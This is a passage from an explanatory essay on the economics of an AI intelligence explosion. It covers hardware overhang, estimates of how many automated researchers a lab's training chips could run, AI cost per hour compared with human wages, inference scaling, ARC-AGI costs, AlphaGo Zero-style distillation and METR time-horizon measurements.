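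Critics had expected software to be the obstacle. Hanson pointed out in 1998 that Moravec's evidence came from fields such as chess and speech recognition, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought progress there depended on computing power. They worked instead on problems where they thought it depended on how much knowledge a program contained. Brown, a physicist at Duke University, joked that with the crossover four years away it was "time to start working on the software", and thought existing computers might already be powerful enough if anyone knew how to program them.

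These estimates don't show whether wage parity is necessary. Moravec assumed that it was, and the others calculated when it would arrive. The brain also shows only how much computation is enough, which may be more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which tells a builder how many are enough, though a better design might need fewer. An AI more efficient than the brain could cost less than a wage while brain-equivalent hardware still cost more, and an inefficient one could cost far more than a wage long after the price of that hardware had fallen below it.

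### Hardware overhang

Chips keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing software. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which large quantities of hardware can switch to running powerful AI as soon as the software exists.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010) argue in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* that if human-level software arrives as soon as anyone can afford to run it, the first AI will use nearly all the computing its makers can buy. They can't run many more copies until they get more hardware, so an intelligence explosion would start at the pace of hardware progress. If the software arrives decades later, its makers can run many copies at once, or a few very fast.

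To illustrate the difference with Grace's numbers, suppose the hardware for one AI worker costs $100 an hour in a certain year, its price falls tenfold every four years, and a company can afford to pay 100 people $100 an hour each.

| When the software arrives | Hourly cost of one AI worker | Cost ratio | AI workers the company can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years before parity | $1,000 | 10 | 10 |
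| At parity | $100 | 1 | 100 |
| 4 years after | $10 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 12 years after | $0.10 | 0.001 | 100,000 |

Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, concludes that it is hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth. In the late case, AI work costs a thousandth of the human wage from the start, so it never passes through wage parity. The low cost makes the takeoff steeper, but when it happens depends on the software.

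Chess offers a measured example. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. hippke, in *Measuring hardware overhang*, found that the modern program Stockfish plays at the same level on a personal computer from 1994. Personal computers were therefore powerful enough for world-class chess three years before Deep Blue's victory, and lacked only the software. However, chess programs improved over many years, so their owners never had the sudden windfall Sandberg describes.

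Some people concluded that building powerful AI early would be safer, while it still needed most of the world's computing hardware and so couldn't multiply suddenly. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* rejects this argument on the ground that intelligence probably has threshold effects. If so, a gradual increase in computing could still abruptly change what AI can do.

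The overhang argument also assumes that software progress depends on insight and that more hardware does little to speed it up. Machine learning weakens that assumption because training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand. As Carlsmith notes, training a system means running it many times. A lab that can train a human-level AI may therefore already have enough chips to run many copies, even if a lack of hardware was what had delayed human-level AI.

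### Prices of working models

Forecasters also began using brain estimates to study the cost of training AI. Carlsmith's figures fed into work by his colleague Ajeya Cotra on when it would become affordable to train various kinds of AI, which is a different question from when running one would cost less than a wage. Once companies sold access to capable models, anyone could price AI work without referring to the brain.

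*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and AI agents on the same tasks. The people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents built on two commercial models cost $0.94 and $2.39, or about 4% and 10% as much. These figures don't establish that the agents were cheaper at acceptable quality, because their work was not reliably good enough and someone may have to check it. The more expensive agent is cheaper than a person only if checking and repairing its work costs less than about $22 per task.

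The price of running AI models has also fallen much faster than the hardware trends. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten each year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Grace's trend, which covered only hardware, was a factor of 1.8 a year.

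Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models on these tests rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning before answering. A forecast based on the brain uses a single price that always falls, whereas the cost of using a real model for a task AI has only just become able to do may start well above the human wage and then fall quickly. If AI costs ten times as much as a person for such a task, its cost would match the person's in 12 to 17 months at the rate of decline Gundlach and colleagues measured, compared with four years on Grace's trend.

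## How many automated researchers a lab's existing chips could run

When a lab finishes training the first AI that can do a researcher's job, the lab already has the chips it used for training. Training takes far more computation than running one copy, so those chips could run a very large number of copies at once. If each copy does one researcher's work, an hour of that work costs the hourly price of the chips divided by the number of copies, which could be a few cents. AI research labour would then be thousands of times cheaper than human labour from the first day.

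### Eth and Davidson's estimate

In Forethought's 2025 report on a software intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that the computing power needed to train a leading model of the time could run "probably hundreds of thousands" of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

The number of copies a company can run rises because companies split a bigger training run's computation between a bigger model and more data. Suppose a company's next run uses 100 times as much computation as the last one and takes just as long, so it needs 100 times as many chips. Under the rule that Eth and Davidson use, the new model is ten times as large and learns from ten times as much data. Each copy needs about ten times as much computation to run, so the larger set of chips can run about ten times as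 many copies.

They expect that by the time AI can do every task in AI software research, its copies will together produce as much as millions of top human researchers. They estimate from attendance at AI conferences that hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do such research, but most don't work on the most capable models. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts the combined staff of the leading labs at roughly 10,000, including non-researchers.

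### Davidson's compute-centric framework

The estimate builds on Davidson's framework for predicting takeoff speed, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023. He credits many of its core ideas to Carl Shulman, who made the hardware overhang argument with Sandberg in 2010.

Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, an AI able to do all cognitive work would take 10³⁶ operations to train and 10¹⁶ operations a second to run. If training lasts 100 days, the chips perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations a second, enough to run about 12 trillion copies. Davidson makes some further assumptions and gets about 10 trillion. Better algorithms reduce both requirements, but the number of copies stays the same if both fall by the same factor.

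An AI that takes less compute to train would arrive sooner, but the lab's chips could run fewer copies of it. Assuming each copy takes the same compute to run, the lab could run about 120,000 copies if training takes 10²⁸ operations, but only about 1,200 if it takes 10²⁶. Davidson warns that if training takes fewer than 10²⁸ operations, there may be too few copies to speed up research significantly.

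Davidson's framework counts a task as automated only if there is enough computing power to cheaply replace the people doing it. This condition rarely delays automation in his simulations, and including it usually changes the length of takeoff by less than a year. He notes that the model implies AI will do the tasks more cheaply than people.

### A cost of five cents an hour

A calculation with smaller, more current numbers shows how the cost can be so low. It measures output in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. It measures the model's size by its number of active parameters, the adjustable numbers the model uses to produce each token.

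| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed during training | 10²⁶ operations over 100 days | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second |
| Computation for each token | 2 operations × 10¹¹ active parameters | 2 × 10¹¹ operations |
| Output if the same chips run the model | speed ÷ computation per token | 58 million tokens a second |
| Number of AI workers | 50 tokens a second each | 1.2 million |
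| Number of chips | 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each | 29,000 |
| Price of all the chips | $2 an hour each | $58,000 an hour |
| Cost of one AI worker | $58,000 ÷ 1.2 million | 5 cents an hour |

A researcher at $250 an hour costs 5,000 times as much as an AI worker, so the cost ratio is 0.0002. Running around the clock all year, 1.2 million AI workers put in as many hours as 5 million people working 2,000 hours a year.

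The chip price and speed are assumptions. The speed is that of a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that during training. The two operations per parameter are one multiplication and one addition, and Epoch AI also counts two.

A model with 100 billion active parameters is probably too small for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The size is reasonable for a 2025 model, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 has between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters. But training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so that run would use about 170 trillion tokens. A lab would more likely train a larger model on less data. With 300 billion active parameters, the same chips could run 390,000 workers at 15 cents an hour each.

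Running a model also tends to use chips less efficiently than training it, because the model writes one token after another and the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, especially when the model is processing a long document. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 5 to 30% of their maximum speed when running models. If the chips in the example achieve 5% instead of 40%, each worker needs eight times as many chips.

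The number of researchers also depends on how many tokens an hour of human work takes. Fifty tokens a second is 180,000 an hour. Epoch AI bases one estimate on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or roughly 30,000 tokens an hour. Its other estimate uses METR's software tasks, on which GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour.

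| Change to the example | AI workers | Cost per worker-hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | $0.05 |
| 300 billion active parameters | 390,000 | $0.15 |
| 1 million tokens for an hour's work | 210,000 | $0.28 |
| Chips at 5% of maximum speed | 145,000 | $0.40 |
| All three | 8,700 | $6.70 |

Epoch AI's estimate falls inside this range. It calculated that in 2025 OpenAI had about 480,000 chips available for running models, enough to run 7 million digital workers for eight hours a day. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 41 cents per hour of work. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 400,000 workers to about 300 million, or from $7 to one cent per hour of work.

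Market prices also suggest that five cents is too low. At the $10 per million tokens that Epoch AI uses for GPT-5, an hour-long software task costs between $1 and $10, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. The chips in the example produce a million tokens for 28 cents. Some of the difference may be profit, but idle chips and a larger model could also contribute.

Labs can easily afford the example's 29,000 chips, which would cost about $510 million a year. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A lab with that budget could run many more AI workers than the example has, although it would also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

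### What one stream of tokens is worth

Even with all three changes, AI work costs less than 3% of the researcher's $250 wage. In the original example, the cost would reach the wage only if one researcher's work took 5,000 streams of tokens, or 900 million tokens an hour. The estimates about chips are unlikely to be wrong by that much, so the result depends on the assumption that one stream of tokens does the work of one researcher.

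The calculation measures how much text the chips can produce, not how good the research is. Producing 50 tokens a second takes the same computing power whether the research is mediocre or brilliant. Epoch AI's token counts don't settle whether models can do a researcher's work, because they come from tasks that GPT-5 could do. If a task is beyond a model's ability, the model may fail no matter how many tokens it produces.

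The example's results depend heavily on its assumption that each worker uses 10¹³ operations a second, a hundredth of what Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match the brain. If a researcher's work takes Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, the chips can run 11,600 workers at $5 an hour each. If it takes the 10¹⁶ in Davidson's framework, they can run 1,160 at $50 an hour each, which is a thousand times the original cost but still a fifth of the wage.

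Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the first systems may need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. In the five-cent example, AI work costs the same as human wages when the AI needs 5,000 seconds of thinking for each human second. The cost of AI work would therefore be below human wages in their favourable case, and close to human wages or above them in their unfavourable case.

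### Whether many weak researchers add up to an excellent one

A million mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one excellent researcher would have. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an example from chess. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat "the World", a team of tens of thousands of people who analysed the position and voted on each move, with suggestions from four world-class players. The paper also notes that in some fields exceptional researchers can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers. Tadepalli makes the same point with Alec Radford and the first-year students.

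The simplest reply is that a lab can copy its best model. The World team was large because ordinary players are common and players as good as Kasparov are rare, but a lab that had trained one model at Kasparov's level could run a million copies of it. Eth and Davidson's estimate is for systems that can already do everything a top researcher does, so the objection doesn't apply to it, though it would apply to an estimate that counted copies of a weaker model as researchers.

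Another reply in Davidson's framework is that quantity can sometimes make up for lower quality, because a model can make many attempts at a problem and submit the best one. In an OpenAI experiment on mathematics problems, generating 100 solutions and choosing among them improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson imagines an AI trained with a hundredth of the computation needed for a fully capable researcher. A lab with enough chips to run 100 billion fully capable researchers might get as much work from this weaker AI as 1 billion of them would do. In the five-cent example, losing 99% of the work would leave the equivalent of about 12,000 researchers at $5 an hour.

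This works only if the lab can tell which attempt is best. Checking the answer to a mathematics problem may take seconds, but finding out whether a research direction was a good choice can take months of experiments. The substitution may also have limits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an analysis in which each technique of this kind replaced about a tenfold increase in training compute, but increased the compute needed to run the model by somewhat more than tenfold. A gain of that size could make up for a modest shortfall in ability, but probably not for the difference between a student and Radford.

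Experience so far supports the objection. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI could already run hundreds of times as many digital workers as the leading labs had employees, and that on tasks GPT-5 could do, these workers cost far less than engineers. No intelligence explosion followed. This wasn't a clean test, because OpenAI used much of that capacity to serve customers. But Epoch AI points out that people could still do many tasks that AI couldn't, however much computation it used. Even millions of cheap digital workers are not enough for an intelligence explosion if they all lack the same necessary skills.

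### What the number of copies means for takeoff

Until AI can do every research task, the tasks left to people limit how much extra copies add. In Davidson's framework, if AI does half of the tasks, people can move to the other half and roughly double the output. On his best guess about how much the human tasks hold back the rest, even unlimited copies would raise output to only eight times the original level. If AI does three-quarters of the tasks, moving people to the rest raises output to four times the original level, and unlimited copies raise it to about 60 times.

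Davidson used this model to estimate the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He guessed that the second would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first. In his central scenario, human investment alone would take about 12 years to provide it, but AI's contribution to research and economic growth would cut this to about five. Across 10,000 simulations with different assumptions, the median was about three years.

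Davidson expected AI to go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year. He thought copies of the AI would increase the labour in software research more than tenfold, and that the first doubling of software efficiency might take a month or less. *Continuous doesn't mean slow* (2023), his essay for Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper's blog Planned Obsolescence, estimates that a lab could multiply its workforce by 100,000.

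Progress would speed up by less than the workforce grows, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Economists often assume that the speed of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to some power below one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a power of 0.75, which means 100 times as many researchers would make progress about 30 times as fast.

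The loss could be smaller for AI. The paper cites research suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication among people is really a fall in average ability as a field grows, because the most able people become researchers first. Copies of a model are all equally able, so adding more would not lower the average. Eth and Davidson add that copies can coordinate more easily than people, for instance by sharing databases.

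It could also be much larger. The paper describes a version in which researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for one experiment's results before designing the next. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of the workforce, and 10 million times as much research effort makes progress about 13 times as fast. The table applies each assumption to smaller increases.

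| Increase in research workforce | No duplication | Power of 0.75 | Power of 0.5 | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 100 times | 100 | 32 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 178 | 32 | 6.2 |

Eth and Davidson suggest that millions of AI researchers would cut the doubling time of AI efficiency from about six months to one or two months. That is only three to six times as fast, close to the most pessimistic column. They call this a ballpark figure and don't derive it from the number of copies.

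Suppose a lab with 1,000 human researchers adds the 1.2 million AI workers from the five-cent example. If progress scales with the number of researchers to the power of 0.75, and we ignore the chips needed for experiments, the lab's progress becomes about 200 times as fast. If it adds only the 8,700 workers that cost $6.70 an hour, progress becomes about five and a half times as fast. Both prices are far below a researcher's wage, so an observer who knew only that AI had passed wage parity could say little about which of these very different takeoffs to expect.

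The workforce would also keep growing after the first day. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software already doubles in efficiency about every six months, which would quadruple the number of copies on the same chips in a year, even if the AI researchers contributed nothing. Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen even faster, about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

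Whether this growth accelerates depends on the returns to research, but a large starting workforce can produce a burst of progress even without acceleration. Eth and Davidson give an example in which the first doubling of AI software takes a month and the returns are 0.7, too low for an explosion. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. After ten months the software is about 30 times as good as when the AI researchers started, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to a year of current progress from software and hardware together.

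## When the first human-level systems cost more than people

The five-cent calculation assumes that one stream of text does one researcher's work. Since late 2024, AI companies have improved their models partly by letting them produce far more text for each task, by reasoning at length before answering or by making many attempts. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord suggests that if AI reaches human level this way, the first human-level systems may cost more than the people they match.

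Companies had previously improved models mainly by training them with more computation. On that trend, Ord expected the first human-level systems to cost much less than human labour, so the profits could immediately pay for more copies. But using ten times as much inference compute on a task can make the system up to ten times as expensive to use, which could eliminate that profit. Ord thought this might have a benefit, because safety researchers could study human-level systems, and world leaders could see them demonstrated, before the systems were cheap enough to transform society.

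### Trading training for inference

Research that Ord cites found that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much training. His rule of thumb uses a value in between:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁴ operations and then gives it 10,000 times the usual inference, which is four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Under the rule, this is equivalent to adding 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training, so the model should perform about as well as one trained with 600 times as many operations.

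More training also makes a model more expensive to run, but by much less. Under the scaling rule that Eth and Davidson use, a model with ten times as much training needs about three times as much computing for each answer. Getting the same improvement from inference alone would take 27 times as much computing per answer under that rule.

| Improvement, as a multiple of training compute | Increase in running cost from more training | Increase in running cost from more inference |
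|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 times | 27 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 720 times |
| 1,000 | 32 times | 19,000 times |

The more computing each copy of a model uses for inference, the fewer copies a company can run on the same chips. If each copy uses a hundred times as much, the company can run only a hundredth as many, so it can put the model to work on only 1% as many tasks on the day it is ready.

Extra inference can't make every weak model capable of research. Ord notes that many techniques plateau, and more computing then achieves nothing until researchers find a better technique. He expected inference to help most on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time.

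Recent progress has depended on extra inference more in some subjects than in others. Gundlach and colleagues compared how fast test scores rose overall with how fast they rose at a fixed running cost. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores rose only about half as fast at a fixed cost. In competition mathematics and programming, the best models improved just 14% and 12% faster than models compared at equal cost. This may be because companies trained these skills with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and doesn't directly raise the cost of running the model. These small differences weaken Ord's premise for the subjects closest to AI research, although the programming data cover only 19 models.

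### From five cents to $500 an hour

An AI worker that costs five cents an hour would cost $5 an hour with 100 times as much inference, and $500 with 10,000 times as much. The larger multiplier is high, but Ord points out that OpenAI ran o3 with 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. The table compares these costs with the $250 an hour that the researcher costs.

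| Inference for each hour of work | Cost per hour | Cost ratio | Copies on the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $0.05 | 0.0002 | 1.2 million |
| 100 times | $5 | 0.02 | 12,000 |
| 5,000 times | $250 | 1 | 240 |
| 10,000 times | $500 | 2 | 120 |

In the last row, the 120 copies working around the clock put in about as many hours as 500 people. The chips cost about $510 million a year, twice what those people would cost.

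The starting cost matters as much as the multiplier. If AI work starts at $6.70 an hour, the less favourable estimate, it takes only 37 times as much inference to reach the researcher's wage. Even if it starts at five cents an hour, 1,000 times as much inference is enough to match the cost of a $50-an-hour worker.

A lab can use more inference for some tasks than for others. If 1% of a researcher's hours need 10,000 times the usual inference and the rest need no extra, a human-level system costs about $5 an hour on average, far less than a researcher. The difficult 1% would still cost twice as much as a researcher, so the lab would save money by giving that work to people, if it could find enough of them.

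### OpenAI's o3 and the ARC-AGI test

OpenAI provided a real example in December 2024, two months before Ord's essay. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are easy for most people but had been very hard for language models. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model earlier that year, solved 5%.

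ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI test, tried a preview version of o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles at two settings (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 solved 75.7% at a cost of about $27 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 87.5% at $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, so o3 cost about 5 times as much as a person at the first setting and about 900 times as much at the second. The second setting used 172 times as much computing as the first and roughly halved the share of puzzles that o3 failed to solve.

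Even these ratios make o3 look better than it was, because people did better work. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the test's original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* quotes Ord's calculation that o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and wrote about 137 pages per attempt, or 43 million words per puzzle.

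The dollar figures are uncertain because o3 had no public price at the time. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, the software developer Simon Willison recorded an early figure of $6,677 for 400 published puzzles at the cheaper setting. That is $17 per puzzle, which implies about $2,900 per puzzle at the expensive setting. In early 2025 ARC Prize began using the much higher price of another model, o1-pro, and estimates rose as high as $30,000. The current figure of $4,560 uses o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. At any of these prices, the expensive setting cost hundreds or thousands of times as much as a person.

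ARC Prize wrote at the time that o3 wasn't yet economical but that such abilities would become competitive with human work "within a fairly short timeline". On this test, they did so in less than 20 months. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Chinese model scored 89.0% on the same kind of unpublished puzzles, at a cost of two cents per puzzle.

| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost ratio |
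|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | $27 | 5 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 900 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | July 2026 | 89.0% | $0.02 | 0.004 |

The cost of scoring at least 87.5% fell more than 200,000-fold. Research costs are unlikely to fall this fast, since making 1,024 attempts was an extremely inefficient way to solve puzzles, and AI companies had a well-known target to improve on. But even compared with the cheaper setting, the cost fell more than 1,300-fold, and DeepSeek's model scored higher.

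The newest version of the test shows the same pattern at an earlier stage. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games whose rules and goals players have to discover for themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% in September 2026 at a cost of $18,817. The set contains 55 games, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Agents & Tool Use*, so each cost about $340. ARC Prize had paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed, so Astra cost about 19 times as much as a person who finished the game. It also used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. This is the situation Ord described, although only for a narrow set of games.

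Astra's results also show that better performance doesn't always require a more expensive run. The highest reasoning setting cost $17,332 for the whole set, while turning reasoning off raised the cost to $23,457 and slightly lowered the score, probably because a model that plans well wastes fewer moves. The software around the model had a larger effect. When ARC Prize let Astra keep its private reasoning from one move to the next, the score at the highest setting rose from 62.7% to 98.6%, and the cost fell by a third.

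### How long the cost stays above the wage

If the cost of a given kind of AI work falls at a steady rate and the human wage stays the same, the delay before parity follows from a short formula:

Years to parity = ln(starting cost ratio) ÷ yearly rate of cost decline

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the rate is the yearly fall in ln(cost), measured in log points. At 1.17 log points a year, the cost falls by a factor of about 3.2 each year, so a starting ratio of 100 falls to 31 after one year, 9.6 after two, 3.0 after three and 0.93 after four. The formula gives ln(100) ÷ 1.17 = 4.61 ÷ 1.17, or about 3.9 years.

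The delay grows with the logarithm of the starting cost. Each tenfold increase in that cost adds the same number of years, so large differences in the starting cost change the delay only moderately.

| Yearly fall in cost | Log points a year | Delay from a ratio of 2 | From 10 | From 100 | From 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 0.8 years | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
| 3.2-fold | 1.17 | 0.6 years | 2.0 years | 3.9 years | 5.9 years |
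| 4.6-fold | 1.53 | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
| 10-fold | 2.30 | 0.3 years | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |

An AI worker that costs $500 an hour, twice as much as the researcher, would match the researcher's cost in about seven months if its cost fell by 1.17 log points a year. There could therefore be little time to study human-level systems while they cost more than people, unless they start out far above the wage.

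The rate of 1.17 is Tadepalli's estimate of progress in software alone. It comes from the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond with open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so sellers face strong competition and their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. Leaving out hardware suits a software intelligence explosion, but a lab that can buy new chips also benefits from falling hardware prices. With hardware included, the same data show the price falling 4.6-fold a year, and the delay at a ratio of 100 shrinks from 3.9 years to 3.0.

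For o3's expensive setting, with a starting ratio of about 900, the formula gives 5.8 years at the software rate and 4.5 years with hardware included. The actual delay was under 20 months. The formula's accuracy depends on the rate used, which can differ greatly between tasks.

### Why estimates of the price decline differ

Because his evidence from GPQA Diamond covers few models and a short period, Tadepalli combines it with three estimates based on training to get 0.92 log points a year, with a range of 0.42 to 2.02. A cost ratio of 100 would take 11 years to fall to parity at the bottom of that range and 2.3 years at the top.

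Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The simplest measure is the price of a million tokens. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that this fell 600-fold, from $60 for OpenAI's GPT-3 in June 2020 to 10 cents for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That is about fourfold a year. Gemini is a far better model, so the price of GPT-3-quality work fell faster. But reasoning models use many more tokens for each task, so the price of a task can fall less than the price of a token.

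Gundlach and colleagues avoid the second problem by calculating the cost of a whole test. This partly explains why their five- to tenfold yearly fall is generally smaller than the 10- to 1,000-fold falls an earlier Epoch AI study found in the price of tokens at a fixed level of performance. They also attribute the gap to their data, which begin in April 2024, after a period when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and include almost ten times as many models for each test.

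Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. A newly achieved ability may therefore get cheaper much faster than an old one, which would shorten the delay before human-level systems cost less than people. The estimated rate also depends on which models are included, since the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 5.3-fold a year among the models that offered the best value, but only 3.8-fold among all models.

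Programming is the closest of the three subjects to AI research, but its estimate is the least certain. The central estimate is that the price falls 4.7-fold per year, with a 90% interval from a 32-fold fall to an increase of almost 50%.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses more recent data, from February 2024 to October 2026, and finds that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 70% a year, or 3.3-fold. This figure covers all causes, not just software, but it is close to Tadepalli's 1.17 log points. Prices fell because companies released new versions of models that offered more for the money, while the price of any particular version barely changed. A lab whose human-level system costs too much therefore can't expect that system to get cheaper over time, and someone will have to build a cheaper one.

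In the same study, the average price buyers paid fell by only 17% a year. Buyers took most of the improvement as more capable models instead of lower prices. AI labs may do the same with automated researchers. The newest system could cost more than a person year after year while each earlier system becomes cheap. Ord later looked for signs of this in METR's data on the hourly cost of AI agents.

### Using expensive AI to train cheap AI

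In the delay formula, the cost falls while a lab waits. Ord also considers a case in which the expensive system itself brings the cost down. A lab can use extra inference during training to produce good work for the next model to learn from, and it pays for that inference only once, as with other training costs.

The clearest precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It combined a neural network with a search procedure. For a given position, the network estimated which moves a skilled player would choose and who was likely to win. In a step called amplification, the search used the network thousands of times to explore possible moves and replies, which produced much stronger play than the network alone but required much more computation.

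DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search favoured and the winners of the games. This step, called distillation, gives the fast network some of the benefit of the slow search. The improved network made the next search stronger, and DeepMind repeated the cycle with 25,000 games of self-play in each round.

After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was better than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it could beat that version 100 games to zero. Ord compares the final results using Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent.

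| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| Best human players | low 3,000s |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The last row matters most for cost because it shows that distillation can greatly reduce the inference an ability needs. After 40 days of training, the network could play at about the level of a human professional without any search, which had once taken a lot of inference. It was still far weaker than the full system, so distillation doesn't make the best performance cheap.

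A lab could try the same with language models. It would start with a model that answers immediately, let it reason at length to reach better answers, and train a new model to give those answers without the long reasoning. The new model would be more capable but cost the same to run, and the lab could repeat the process. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation may be one reason prices fall fastest for the most capable models, though they don't test this.

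This gives a lab a reason to buy AI work at more than the human wage. Suppose it buys a million hours of work from the AI worker that costs $500 an hour, and uses the results to train a successor that does the same job for $5 an hour. The work costs $500 million, not counting the cost of training. Each hour of the successor's work saves $245 compared with the $250 researcher, so the lab recovers the $500 million after about 2 million hours. A thousand copies running around the clock would work that many hours in about 12 weeks.

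People could supply a million hours of work for half the price, but that work might be less useful for training. Finished human work usually leaves out most of the thinking behind it, whereas a lab can record an AI's reasoning in full. The lab also may not be able to hire the 500 researchers it would need to get a million hours of work in a year. And if amplification takes an AI beyond the best people, as it did in Go, no human work can replace the training data the AI produces.

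It is uncertain whether this would work for research. A game of Go always has a clear winner, so the training signal was reliable. Mathematical proofs and computer programs can often be checked almost as reliably, but research ideas take much longer to check. Ord warns that the process might soon plateau, need ever larger models or take years of engineering. If each new model had to be much larger than the last, it would also cost more to run, which would reduce the saving.

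If it does work, human-level AI that still costs more than people could contribute to an intelligence explosion by producing a system that costs less than human wages. The delay before AI becomes cheaper than people could then be much shorter than past price trends imply. A lab could also repeat the cycle privately, so outsiders might miss the period in which Ord hoped they could study expensive human-level systems. He notes that the EU's AI Act requires oversight of such models only when companies deploy them.

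## The dispute over what METR's data say about AI's hourly cost

Puzzles and games have little in common with AI research, so the bills for o3 and Astra don't show whether the newest models cost more than people at technical work. METR's time-horizon tests are better evidence, because they consist of programming, machine learning and security tasks that METR has also paid people to do. Every few months, new AI agents can do longer tasks than the previous best. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord examined whether the agents' cost for each hour's worth of human work is rising too, and found moderate evidence that it is. A critic who reanalysed METR's data in 2026 found no increase and put the cost at about 3% of a person's pay.

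### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent is a model inside a program that lets it run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. METR tests agents on more than a hundred tasks. The easiest, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a small table of data takes several minutes. In one of the hardest, a machine learning engineer needs about eight hours to make a decent repair to a partly scrambled neural network.

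For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the time people need increases. The agent's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. It therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

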